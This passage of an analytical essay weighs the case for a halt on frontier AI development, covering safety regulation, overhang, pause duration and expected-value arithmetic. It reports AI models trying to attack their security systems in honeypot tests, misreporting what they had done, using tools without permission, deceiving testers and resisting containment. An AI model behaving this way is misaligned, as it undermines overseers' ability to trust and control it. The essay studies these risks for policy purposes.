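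The argument therefore only partly supports premise 2. It gives good reason to think survival would take deliberate effort, since a system indifferent to people would have no need to preserve the air they breathe. Critch and Krueger leave open whether that effort would fail or come too late, and mention only in passing that people could agree never to build such systems.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

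Critch and Krueger point to two bodies of research on hazardous technology that suggest opposite answers. One began with the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow was interested in systems that are both complex, so that their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anybody can step in. In such a system, small faults will sooner or later combine into a large accident, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow argued for abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power altogether rather than relying on better management.

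The other body of research is about organisations that have run dangerous systems for decades with very few serious accidents. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations rehearse constantly, keep backups for people as well as equipment, encourage staff to report their own errors, and let junior staff stop an operation that looks wrong. If AI companies could work like this, premise 2 would be much weaker.

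The Hugging Face incident fits Perrow's account well. A safety test created the hazard, because the testers had to reduce some safeguards to learn what the models could do, and the remaining controls failed. The high-reliability research applies less well to AI companies. An aircraft carrier's crew lands similar planes thousands of times and gets better at it, but an AI company has to manage a new and partly unfamiliar model every few months.

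The standard for success is also higher. Decades without a disaster is an excellent record for an air traffic system, but people would have to live alongside a prepotent system indefinitely, and a single failure could cause extinction. Even an organisation that fails once in a thousand years on average has roughly a 10% chance of failing in any one century.

Perrow's theory doesn't prove premise 2 either. It predicts accidents, and people recover from nearly all accidents, including Three Mile Island. The theory supports a halt only if an accident with advanced AI could be irreversible.

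### The case that alignment will come too late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, expects this kind of accident. The institute began with technical alignment research and has worked mostly on policy and public communication since 2023. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give the institute's view that AI companies are on track to build superintelligence with "no robust means to steer and control" its behavior. They regard loss of control, probably ending in extinction, as the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon.

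Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt on frontier development because they think superintelligence may arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, while the understanding needed to build it safely could take decades of research. They do not say that alignment is impossible, and the halt would end once the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue without catastrophe. Since governments do not yet agree that a halt is necessary, Barnett and Scher propose first building what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development on demand. Someone who doubts premise 2 could still support building it, since it would be useful if the premise turned out to be true.

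Yudkowsky gives reasons why working faster might not help. In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Everything they learn before then comes from systems too weak to do that, and many things change at once when a system becomes that capable. For instance, it may understand that people are testing it, or have options that its training never covered. Yudkowsky compares training to natural selection, which favoured behaviour that left descendants in the ancestral environment but did not give humans the aim of reproducing as such, and humans went on to invent contraception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares liken the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot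 recover for repairs after launch.

The comparison with evolution is suggestive but loose, because AI developers can to some extent inspect the systems they are training and change their methods after a bad result, and natural selection could do neither. The argument about the first critical try is stronger because it assumes only that a test on a harmless system might fail to predict what a dangerous one will do, so it doesn't depend on any particular theory of how training goes wrong.

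### Learning from real systems

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano agreed that developers have to get the first critical try right, but he still expected them to learn a great deal about alignment beforehand from experiments and failures on weaker systems. If capability grows gradually, the last harmless system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so most of what developers learn from the harmless system will apply to the dangerous one.

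The best reply to premise 2, and one that companies rely on, is that researchers who stopped at today's models would be studying the wrong systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that advances by deploying systems step by step, on the grounds that theory alone cannot predict every problem. Similarly, nobody could have written a good manual on metal fatigue in pressurised cabins before aircraft flew.

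There is some evidence that the method works. In an account of models that carry out very long tasks, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents. Researchers turned the failures they had seen into tests, and as the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in actual use. The improvement in actual use is important because a model can learn to pass a test without improving at anything else.

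OpenAI's Astra is a larger example. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built "honeypot" tests, which give a model very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, when run without its production safeguards. Astra never did, although it was much better at hacking. Within months, OpenAI's researchers had greatly reduced a dangerous behaviour in a more capable model, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple version of Yudkowsky's argument.

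This result should give only limited comfort. OpenAI designed the tests around a failure it already knew about, so a clean score is mainly evidence about that failure and closely related ones. Also, if a model passes *n* independent tests without failing, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be nearly one in 1,000, which would mean almost a million failures in a billion tasks. That may be acceptable if each failure wastes an afternoon, but not if a single failure could be fatal. Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

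Developers do learn from real systems how to make the next system safer, and they would probably not have learned it as quickly from theory. Whether that is enough to defeat premise 2 depends on how well the lessons apply to more dangerous systems, and nobody has yet tried them on one that could kill everyone. A minister who finds Christiano more convincing than Yudkowsky still has to decide what should happen if the lessons stop applying, and safety regulation is supposed to specify that.

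### Safety regulation as the alternative

Premise 5 is that no milder restriction would work as well as a halt. Safety regulation is the most serious alternative, and its strict form has several parts.

The first is a set of tests that a model must pass before release. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a certain amount of training compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Capability tests measure what a model can do if someone tries to make it do harm. Alignment tests, such as the honeypots, measure what it does unprompted when it could easily misbehave. Testers also check whether outsiders can trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of such attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.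 Other layers of protection have to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

Auditors make it harder for a company to grade its own work, but how much they can find depends on their access. An auditor who receives only the finished model cannot see how the company trained it, which warnings the staff ignored, or what stronger models the company is running internally. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access much like that of employees, and compared their role to that of bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This kind of access covers the period before release, when the models may be most dangerous, but the auditors can only report what they find and cannot stop a training run.

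Amodei's proposal would separately give the government the power to stop or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, with protections against political favouritism. So far, the American government has relied partly on requests. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

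The remaining part is the company's promise to stop at a danger level it has defined beforehand. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready. Setting the threshold early matters because a company with a finished product and impatient customers will be tempted to decide that the danger is tolerable.

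OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern. The company will not deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

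Since September 2026 OpenAI has argued for going further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the later, task-based stage of training, continues. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those nuclear operators write. OpenAI admits that this is still an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complications. Several senior managers would review the document and each could veto the run, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, training would pause automatically. These are the practices of a high-reliability organisation, in which many people can stop the work without asking permission.

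### When a rule becomes a conditional halt

Some of these arrangements come close to a conditional halt. A rule is a conditional halt, even if it is called something else, when a company must stop training until someone supplies evidence of safety. It is ordinary product regulation if the company may keep training without that evidence and only has to delay the release.

| Arrangement | What stops if the evidence is missing | Who decides |
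| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's proposal | Release | The government, after a third party's tests |
| OpenAI's framework, "High" level | Release | The company |
| OpenAI's framework, "Critical" level | Development, unless safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | The company |
| OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases | The training run | Several senior managers, each with a veto |
| Barnett and Scher's halt | All frontier development and deployment, worldwide | Governments, once the field has justified confidence |

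In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. It also classified Astra as its first "Critical" model, for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

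OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a company can stop on safety grounds and start again under stricter rules, so a real halt can be temporary. It is weaker evidence that such promises could replace a halt imposed from outside, because OpenAI decided how long to stop, wrote the conditions for restarting and judged that it had met them, and nothing obliged its competitors to stop.

OpenAI has since asked for common rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Before going past each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. If the standard were strict and applied to every developer, this would be a conditional halt much like the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, except that the public would have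 no say. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and high under either light regulation or an American government project to build advanced AI first. These ratings are their own judgements, and they omit the option most damaging to premise 5, which is strict regulation that covers training and lets a developer continue after proving its system safe. The case for choosing a halt over that kind of regulation has to rest on a narrower argument.

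One argument for stopping the research is that testers can examine a system only once it exists, at least in a partly trained form. That is early enough if the danger begins at release, but if it begins when the system first runs inside the company, the test itself exposes people to the danger, as the Hugging Face incident did on a small scale. A regulator can deal with this by stopping training well below the dangerous level and letting it continue only when smaller models give reliable evidence about larger ones. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. But perplexity tracks general ability, and a smooth improvement in prediction does not show when a model will become able to deceive its testers. If no measure can predict that, a careful regulator would have to refuse permission every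 time, which amounts to a halt.

So premise 5 is false if regulation covers training, stops it by default, and relies on tests that can detect the danger in advance, but it looks true if regulation covers only release.

### What happened when the tests failed

OpenAI put part of this into practice on 28 September 2026, when it scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*), which it had planned for October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pressed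 on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

This case is encouraging for supporters of regulation. The tests found a fault before any customer encountered it, and a company under commercial pressure gave up a product because of the result. A rule requiring every developer to do the same would have prevented any harm the model might have caused after release, without halting research.

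The case also gives some support to premise 2. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Its successor was more capable but less honest, so the progress on alignment had not carried over reliably from one version to the next. The tests detected this model's deception, but they cannot show how many models would deceive people and still pass.

The decision also did not stop development. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra and run it internally for testing, and it planned to focus on making future models, which it expected to be even more capable, safer. The episode is good evidence that testing can substitute for a ban on releasing a particular model, but it provides little evidence about whether testing can substitute for a decision not to build one.

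That gap matters more if the strongest models stay inside the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far stronger than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

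These are the opinions of employees, and a news report cannot show how many of their colleagues agree. A model may also be unfit for release because criminals could use it, even if it is far from able to cause extinction. But employees have seen test results that outsiders have not, so their doubts are evidence against the assumption that safety work is keeping up. A company could obey a rule on release and still use the model for its own AI research, where recursive self-improvement would begin. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

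Regulation could also cover internal use. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra already describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff start using it. This catches a dangerous model earlier than a release test would, but only after training has produced it.

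## Whether a halt lowers the risk or only postpones it

While a halt lasts, nobody trains the dangerous system, so it can't kill anyone. For premise 3 to be true, people must also be safer after the halt ends. If developers then build the same system and understand it no better, the halt has postponed the risk without lowering it. A halt lowers the risk if people use the time to make the system safer to build, or if the halt never ends.

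Amodei (2026) and Lifland (2026) agree that people can change the risk, but they disagree about how much safer AI can be made in a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks companies can build it safely without stopping. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

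### What the time could buy

Supporters of a halt want to use the time to do safety research, build institutions to govern AI, hold public debates and develop verification tools. Of these, safety research depends most on having strong models to study.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Amodei compares work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and break into computers, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

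This argument for pacing also strengthens the case for a halt. Researchers limited to today's models would still have plenty to study. For example, they could try to find out why GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, which would require only those two models. But they could not study faults that appear only in stronger systems, so they would probably learn more in the first years of a halt than in later ones, unless theoretical work could replace experiments.

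Whether a pause lowers the risk also depends on how companies use their compute in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of losing control. If companies pause capabilities research for about a year and give its compute to safety research, that chance falls by 21 to 68 percentage points, depending on how safety research works. But if safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown can increase the risk, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer. In that case, cutting capabilities research from 50% of compute to 7.7% extends the period from 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points. The inputs are the AI Futures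 Project's judgements, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

Institutions have much less need for stronger models. A government can write licensing rules and train inspectors with the models it has, though it will know less about what to test for in models that don't exist yet. Public debate can also continue, but people learn about a technology partly by living with it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that society prepares for powerful AI largely through wide use of weaker AI, and that frightening demonstrations are only a partial substitute.

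Verification tools depend on chips and inspectors, and hardly at all on new models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that can distinguish running an existing model from training a new one. Until these exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. Developing such tools can help a halt last longer by making it easier to check.

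### The 2023 debate

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary published that October, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. Many of the participants had signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the organisers found nobody to defend that proposal.

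Nora Belrose argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), holding, like OpenAI, that researchers learn alignment by working on real systems. A pause would limit them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. As evidence, Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and worked mainly on theory. Belrose thought this work produced little of use and several misleading ideas, and said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then at the forefront of the theory, had since admitted failure.

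Daniel Filan objected that the theorists had got some things right, and that Bostrom had described something like the direction alignment research later took. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour was much evidence that it was aligned, since a system might say nice things to the people who control it while having other goals. In the comments under *AI pause will likely backfire*, a defender of the pause called it a stop-gap that would allow stronger international regulation. Belrose answered that calling it a stop-gap didn't make the regulation more likely, and asked whether a pause would be worse than nothing if the regulation didn't follow.

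David Manheim, who wanted a monitoring agency for frontier models, came to think that supporters and opponents of a pause differed mostly in their predictions and very little in their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that a particular system was safe.

Three years later, Belrose seems to have been right that stronger models would teach researchers more, but too optimistic about alignment. GPT-4's successors gave researchers much more to study, partly because they misbehaved in ways that GPT-4 could not. Belrose's argument about research is therefore a stronger objection to a halt in 2023 than to one now.

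### The overhang objection

Belrose's other main worry was overhang, the hardware or know-how that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump when it ends. The jump comes about like this:

1. A rule stops developers from training larger models, but factories keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better methods.
2. The gap widens between the largest model anyone has trained and the largest anyone could train. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. After ten years it would have grown 16-fold (2⁴), and after twenty years 256-fold (2⁸).
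3. The rule ends, and developers put all of this to use at once.
4. Capability leaps past the levels at which they would otherwise have tested weaker systems and corrected their methods.

The last step would make it less likely that the last harmless system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, as Christiano hopes. A halt could therefore take away developers' best opportunity to learn, even though it was meant to give them time to do so.

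The jump could be far larger than Belrose's figures suggest, because the number of chips grows too and AI can now do AI research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) estimates the jump under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan's aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a race. The deal would hold back software from about 2030, while the stock of compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes recursive self-improvement about five times faster. The process would therefore run about 25 times faster (5²) if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster (5⁴) if it collapsed in 2040. Self-improvement that would have taken a year would take about two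 weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

One reply is that a halt can cover chips as well. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new chip factories and additional compute, while allowing slow progress through software alone. A drawback for safety is that getting the same ability out of less compute may mean using models that reason in a form people can't follow, whereas large models can reason in text that people can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would let the chips accumulate but make them easy to destroy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches held by the rival and data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy a cheater's data centres, since it would lose its own in return and the cheater might already have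 copied its model elsewhere.

History gives some reason to think that AI progress would not quickly return to its old trend after a halt. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catching up. Only the land speed record came close. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 someone put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose rapidly for two years without quite regaining its old trend. One explanation for the lack of other cases is that governments seldom lift restrictions completely. Another is that a halt drives away investors and talented people, who return slowly if at all. Chip progress would also slow if AI companies, which are among chipmakers' biggest customers, stopped buying.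 But none of the technologies in those graphs could do its own research, so they are weak evidence about how fast AI would catch up.

Progress could also be uneven without a halt. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because better models speed up the research. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer of 2026 for this reason. To count overhang against a halt, critics have to show that the jump in capability afterwards would be worse than the acceleration already under way.

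An overhang also does no harm unless someone uses it suddenly. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, it is dangerous only if the limit ends abruptly or developers evade it, and if progress can then catch up to where it would have been. Progress would probably not catch up fully, because a very large training run goes better if the developer has recently done one a tenth of the size. If governments lift the limit gradually, the extra compute may even help. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that waited a year could follow its original path at the same speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the freed compute for safety research. It would do so only if somebody held it to that speed. Belrose expected politics to make governments lift a pause rapidly or haphazardly, and nothing in the technology prevents that.

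### Six months, five years or decades

A six-month pause is long enough to write a safety protocol but probably too short to solve a research problem. In 2023 it might not have delayed anything, because most people in the debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run.

A short pause does better if it comes at the right moment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to launch superintelligence from the standpoint of people already alive, who will die of something else if it comes too late. For many of the settings tried, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers have the most relevant system available to study. That moment is hard to recognise, and Bostrom concedes that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

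Anthropic is trying an even shorter restriction. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly little. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the industry to stop.

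A five-year pause would allow time to set up a regulator and run several rounds of experiments. Scher and colleagues accept that it might reduce the risk substantially, but say that it also might not be enough. A pause may be hard to sustain for that long if the supply of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have more chips, so the leader would have less time to respond. Both sides would therefore have to pay for closer monitoring as the pause went on, and after about 19 months this would cost at least one of them more than the agreement was worth to it. If monitoring were half the price, that point would come after about 32 months.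 On these illustrative numbers, the five-year pause in Plan A, from 2035 to 2040, would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in chips or a larger benefit from the pause.

Barnett and Scher want a halt to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". They regard a short pause as the time to set up the monitoring for a longer one. They expect the halt to take decades mainly because the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the safety problems it knows about, and has probably not discovered every problem. Scher and colleagues add that governments would want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power even if alignment proved easy. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the work went well.

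A common objection is that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help might not solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to create. They add that developers would need good reason to trust the systems' answers. They admit that relying on AI for this research might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

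The case for a halt lasting decades has two weak points. First, governments may not be able to shorten a halt when they want to. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) pointed to moratoria, such as the one on nuclear tests above ground, that were supposed to be temporary and became permanent. Second, the difficulty of a problem justifies a long wait only if more time would help solve it. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises Bostrom's finding that the longest delays are worthwhile when safety research advances at a moderate rate. If it advances very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly advances at all, waiting gains little. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult therefore needs a further reason to believe that thirty years of work on permitted models would solve it.

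### Knowing when to end it

An exit condition is a stated test for when development may resume. Without one, nobody can judge whether the halt is achieving anything. It will probably end abruptly, when a government loses patience or becomes afraid of a rival, and an abrupt end makes an overhang dangerous.

Of the conditions for ending a halt, a fixed date is the easiest to check, but development then resumes even if no one has learned anything. The *Statement on Superintelligence* instead asks for "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable. It doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. After the Forecasting Research Institute's long discussions, one group of participants still put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The first group could keep the halt going indefinitely if consensus means near-unanimity, while the outcome depends on who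 is polled if it means a majority.

Governments could make the condition testable by setting a panel, a question and a threshold in advance. For example, they might require nine out of ten panel members to put the risk below 0.1%. Everyone could then see whether the panel had reached the threshold, though not whether the panel's estimates were right. The statement's other condition, "strong public buy-in", also needs a poll question and a threshold set in advance, because people's answers depend on the wording.

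Barnett and Scher's condition, "justified confidence", is vaguer still, since it leaves open who must be confident and what would justify it. Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions: an alignment field that has solved its problems successfully for years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to take development forward. Outsiders could check the field's track record, but it would cover only the weaker models that the halt allowed. The most direct evidence about superintelligence would come from building it, which the halt prevents.

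Lifting the halt in stages would partly avoid this circle. A regulator would allow one slightly stronger model at a time, and would allow the next only if researchers had correctly predicted how the last one would behave. People could check those predictions, and the gradual rise would limit the overhang. However, each step would have to be small enough for people to survive a wrong prediction.

### Other dangers in the meantime

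A long halt would also leave people exposed to other threats that advanced AI might reduce. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) names synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as the main ones. It concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it otherwise.

*Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but the chance of death or severe social decline over the next century without AI at more than 50%, with engineered diseases the most likely cause. It therefore favours short, carefully designed pauses over a permanent stop. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since people can recover from social decline.

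Background risk counts against a halt only to the extent that AI would have reduced it. An asteroid that AI could not have deflected would strike with or without a halt. Barnett and Scher would allow narrow AI for biology and medicine during a moratorium, which would preserve some of AI's protection against background risks. AI could also make engineered diseases more likely, as well as help to stop them, so a halt could lower that risk too.

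### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if developers carry on, and a halt lasts ten years. These numbers are invented for illustration.

- Safety work during the halt removes 40% of the risk from AI, which falls from 10% to 6%.
- Overhang makes the remaining risk one sixth larger, which brings it to 7%.
- Other threats carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and advanced AI would have removed half of it. Over ten years the halt therefore adds about 0.5 percentage points.

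The total is 7.5%, so the halt lowers the risk by a quarter. The table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the others unchanged, before the halt raised the risk.

| Assumption | Value in the example | The halt raises total risk if the value is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the AI risk that safety work removes | 40% | Below about 19% |
| Increase in the remaining risk from overhang | 17% | Above about 58% |
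| Background risk that AI would have removed | 0.05% a year | Above 0.3% a year |
| Risk from AI at the start | 10% | Below about 1.7% |

The answer is most sensitive to the first assumption, the yield of safety work. Halving that yield would change the answer, whereas overhang would have to be more than three times as harmful as in the example, or the preventable background risk six times as large. Nobody has measured the yield, so an error of that size is entirely possible. If researchers learned nothing in the ten years, the total risk would rise to about 12.2%, higher than if developers had carried on.

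Sceptics can oppose a halt without being careless about extinction because they think the starting risk from AI is low. If that risk is only 0.12%, the same halt reduces it to about 0.08% but adds 0.5 points of background risk, making the total nearly five times as high. This argument requires a sceptic to believe that advanced AI could remove at least 0.004% a year of extinction risk from other causes.

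## Whether the benefits given up outweigh the risk

A halt can lower the risk of extinction and still do more harm than good. About 60 million people die each year, mostly of disease and old age, and advanced AI might prevent many of these deaths. Premise 4 concerns whether the reduction in risk outweighs the loss of those lives. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large the reduction would have to be to justify a halt.

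### A break-even for people now alive

Suppose that advanced AI would prevent every death. With a world population of some 8.2 billion, a year's delay then costs the lives of

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73%

of the people alive. Extinction would kill all of them, so each percentage point off its probability saves 1% of them in expectation. A year's delay is therefore worth it only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.07 points is enough.

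In the illustrative calculation above, a ten-year halt lowered the total risk from 10% to 7.5%, or 0.25 percentage points a year. That halt would save more lives than it lost only if AI could prevent fewer than about a third of all deaths.

The arithmetic also limits how long a halt can be worthwhile, because a halt cannot remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 10% and AI would prevent all deaths, a halt that removed the whole risk would stop being worthwhile after about 14 years. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptical forecasters estimate, the limit is 60 days.

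A one-year halt could lead to 60 million more deaths even though medical progress is slow. New drugs need years of clinical trials, so AI would not prevent that many deaths in its first year, but a halt would delay the whole process by a year. If deaths would have fallen to zero over 20 years, they would start falling a year later, and the total by the end would be 60 million higher. The halt would lead to fewer extra deaths if medicine can advance without the forbidden systems. Barnett and Scher would exempt narrow AI for medicine, and doctors could go on using existing models, so the halt would add only the deaths that a stronger general system is needed to prevent, and nobody knows how many there are.

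The calculation treats every death as equally bad. This is fair if AI can reverse ageing, because an 80-year-old who dies just before the cure arrives then loses about as many years as a child would. But if AI gave each person it saved only ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even would fall to about 0.18 percentage points. The break-even also falls if AI is likely to go wrong. If the system has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay prevents only half as many rescues on average.

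The sum also leaves out everything else that AI might bring, such as wealth, and everyone who has not yet been born.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of the two models in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, a society runs a powerful AI for T years. Meanwhile consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The society gets the highest expected welfare if it stops when

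v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c in a year, and u′(c) is the well-being a little more consumption would add. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until the gamble is no longer worth taking.

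Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the historical American rate, and δ at 1%, which he chose only for illustration. The society should then stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
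| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as the doubling before it (γ = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The 1% value for δ is made up. If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, whichever γ applies, even in the case where a δ of 1% allowed forty years of AI.

The answer also differs between rich and poor. Jones points out that people with little have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to take the risk. With γ = 1 and δ = 2%, the formula still favours running the AI for anyone who consumes less than about $15,000 a year, which is most of the world's population, provided that they otherwise value life and money as Americans do.

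Jones's other model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. Society either adopts the AI, with a one-time probability δ that everyone dies, or never adopts it. It should adopt if δ is below

δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI

where U₀ is total discounted welfare without AI and U_AI is welfare with an AI that turns out well. For γ = 2 and Jones's other assumptions, welfare depends on the growth rate g and the yearly death rate m:

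U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

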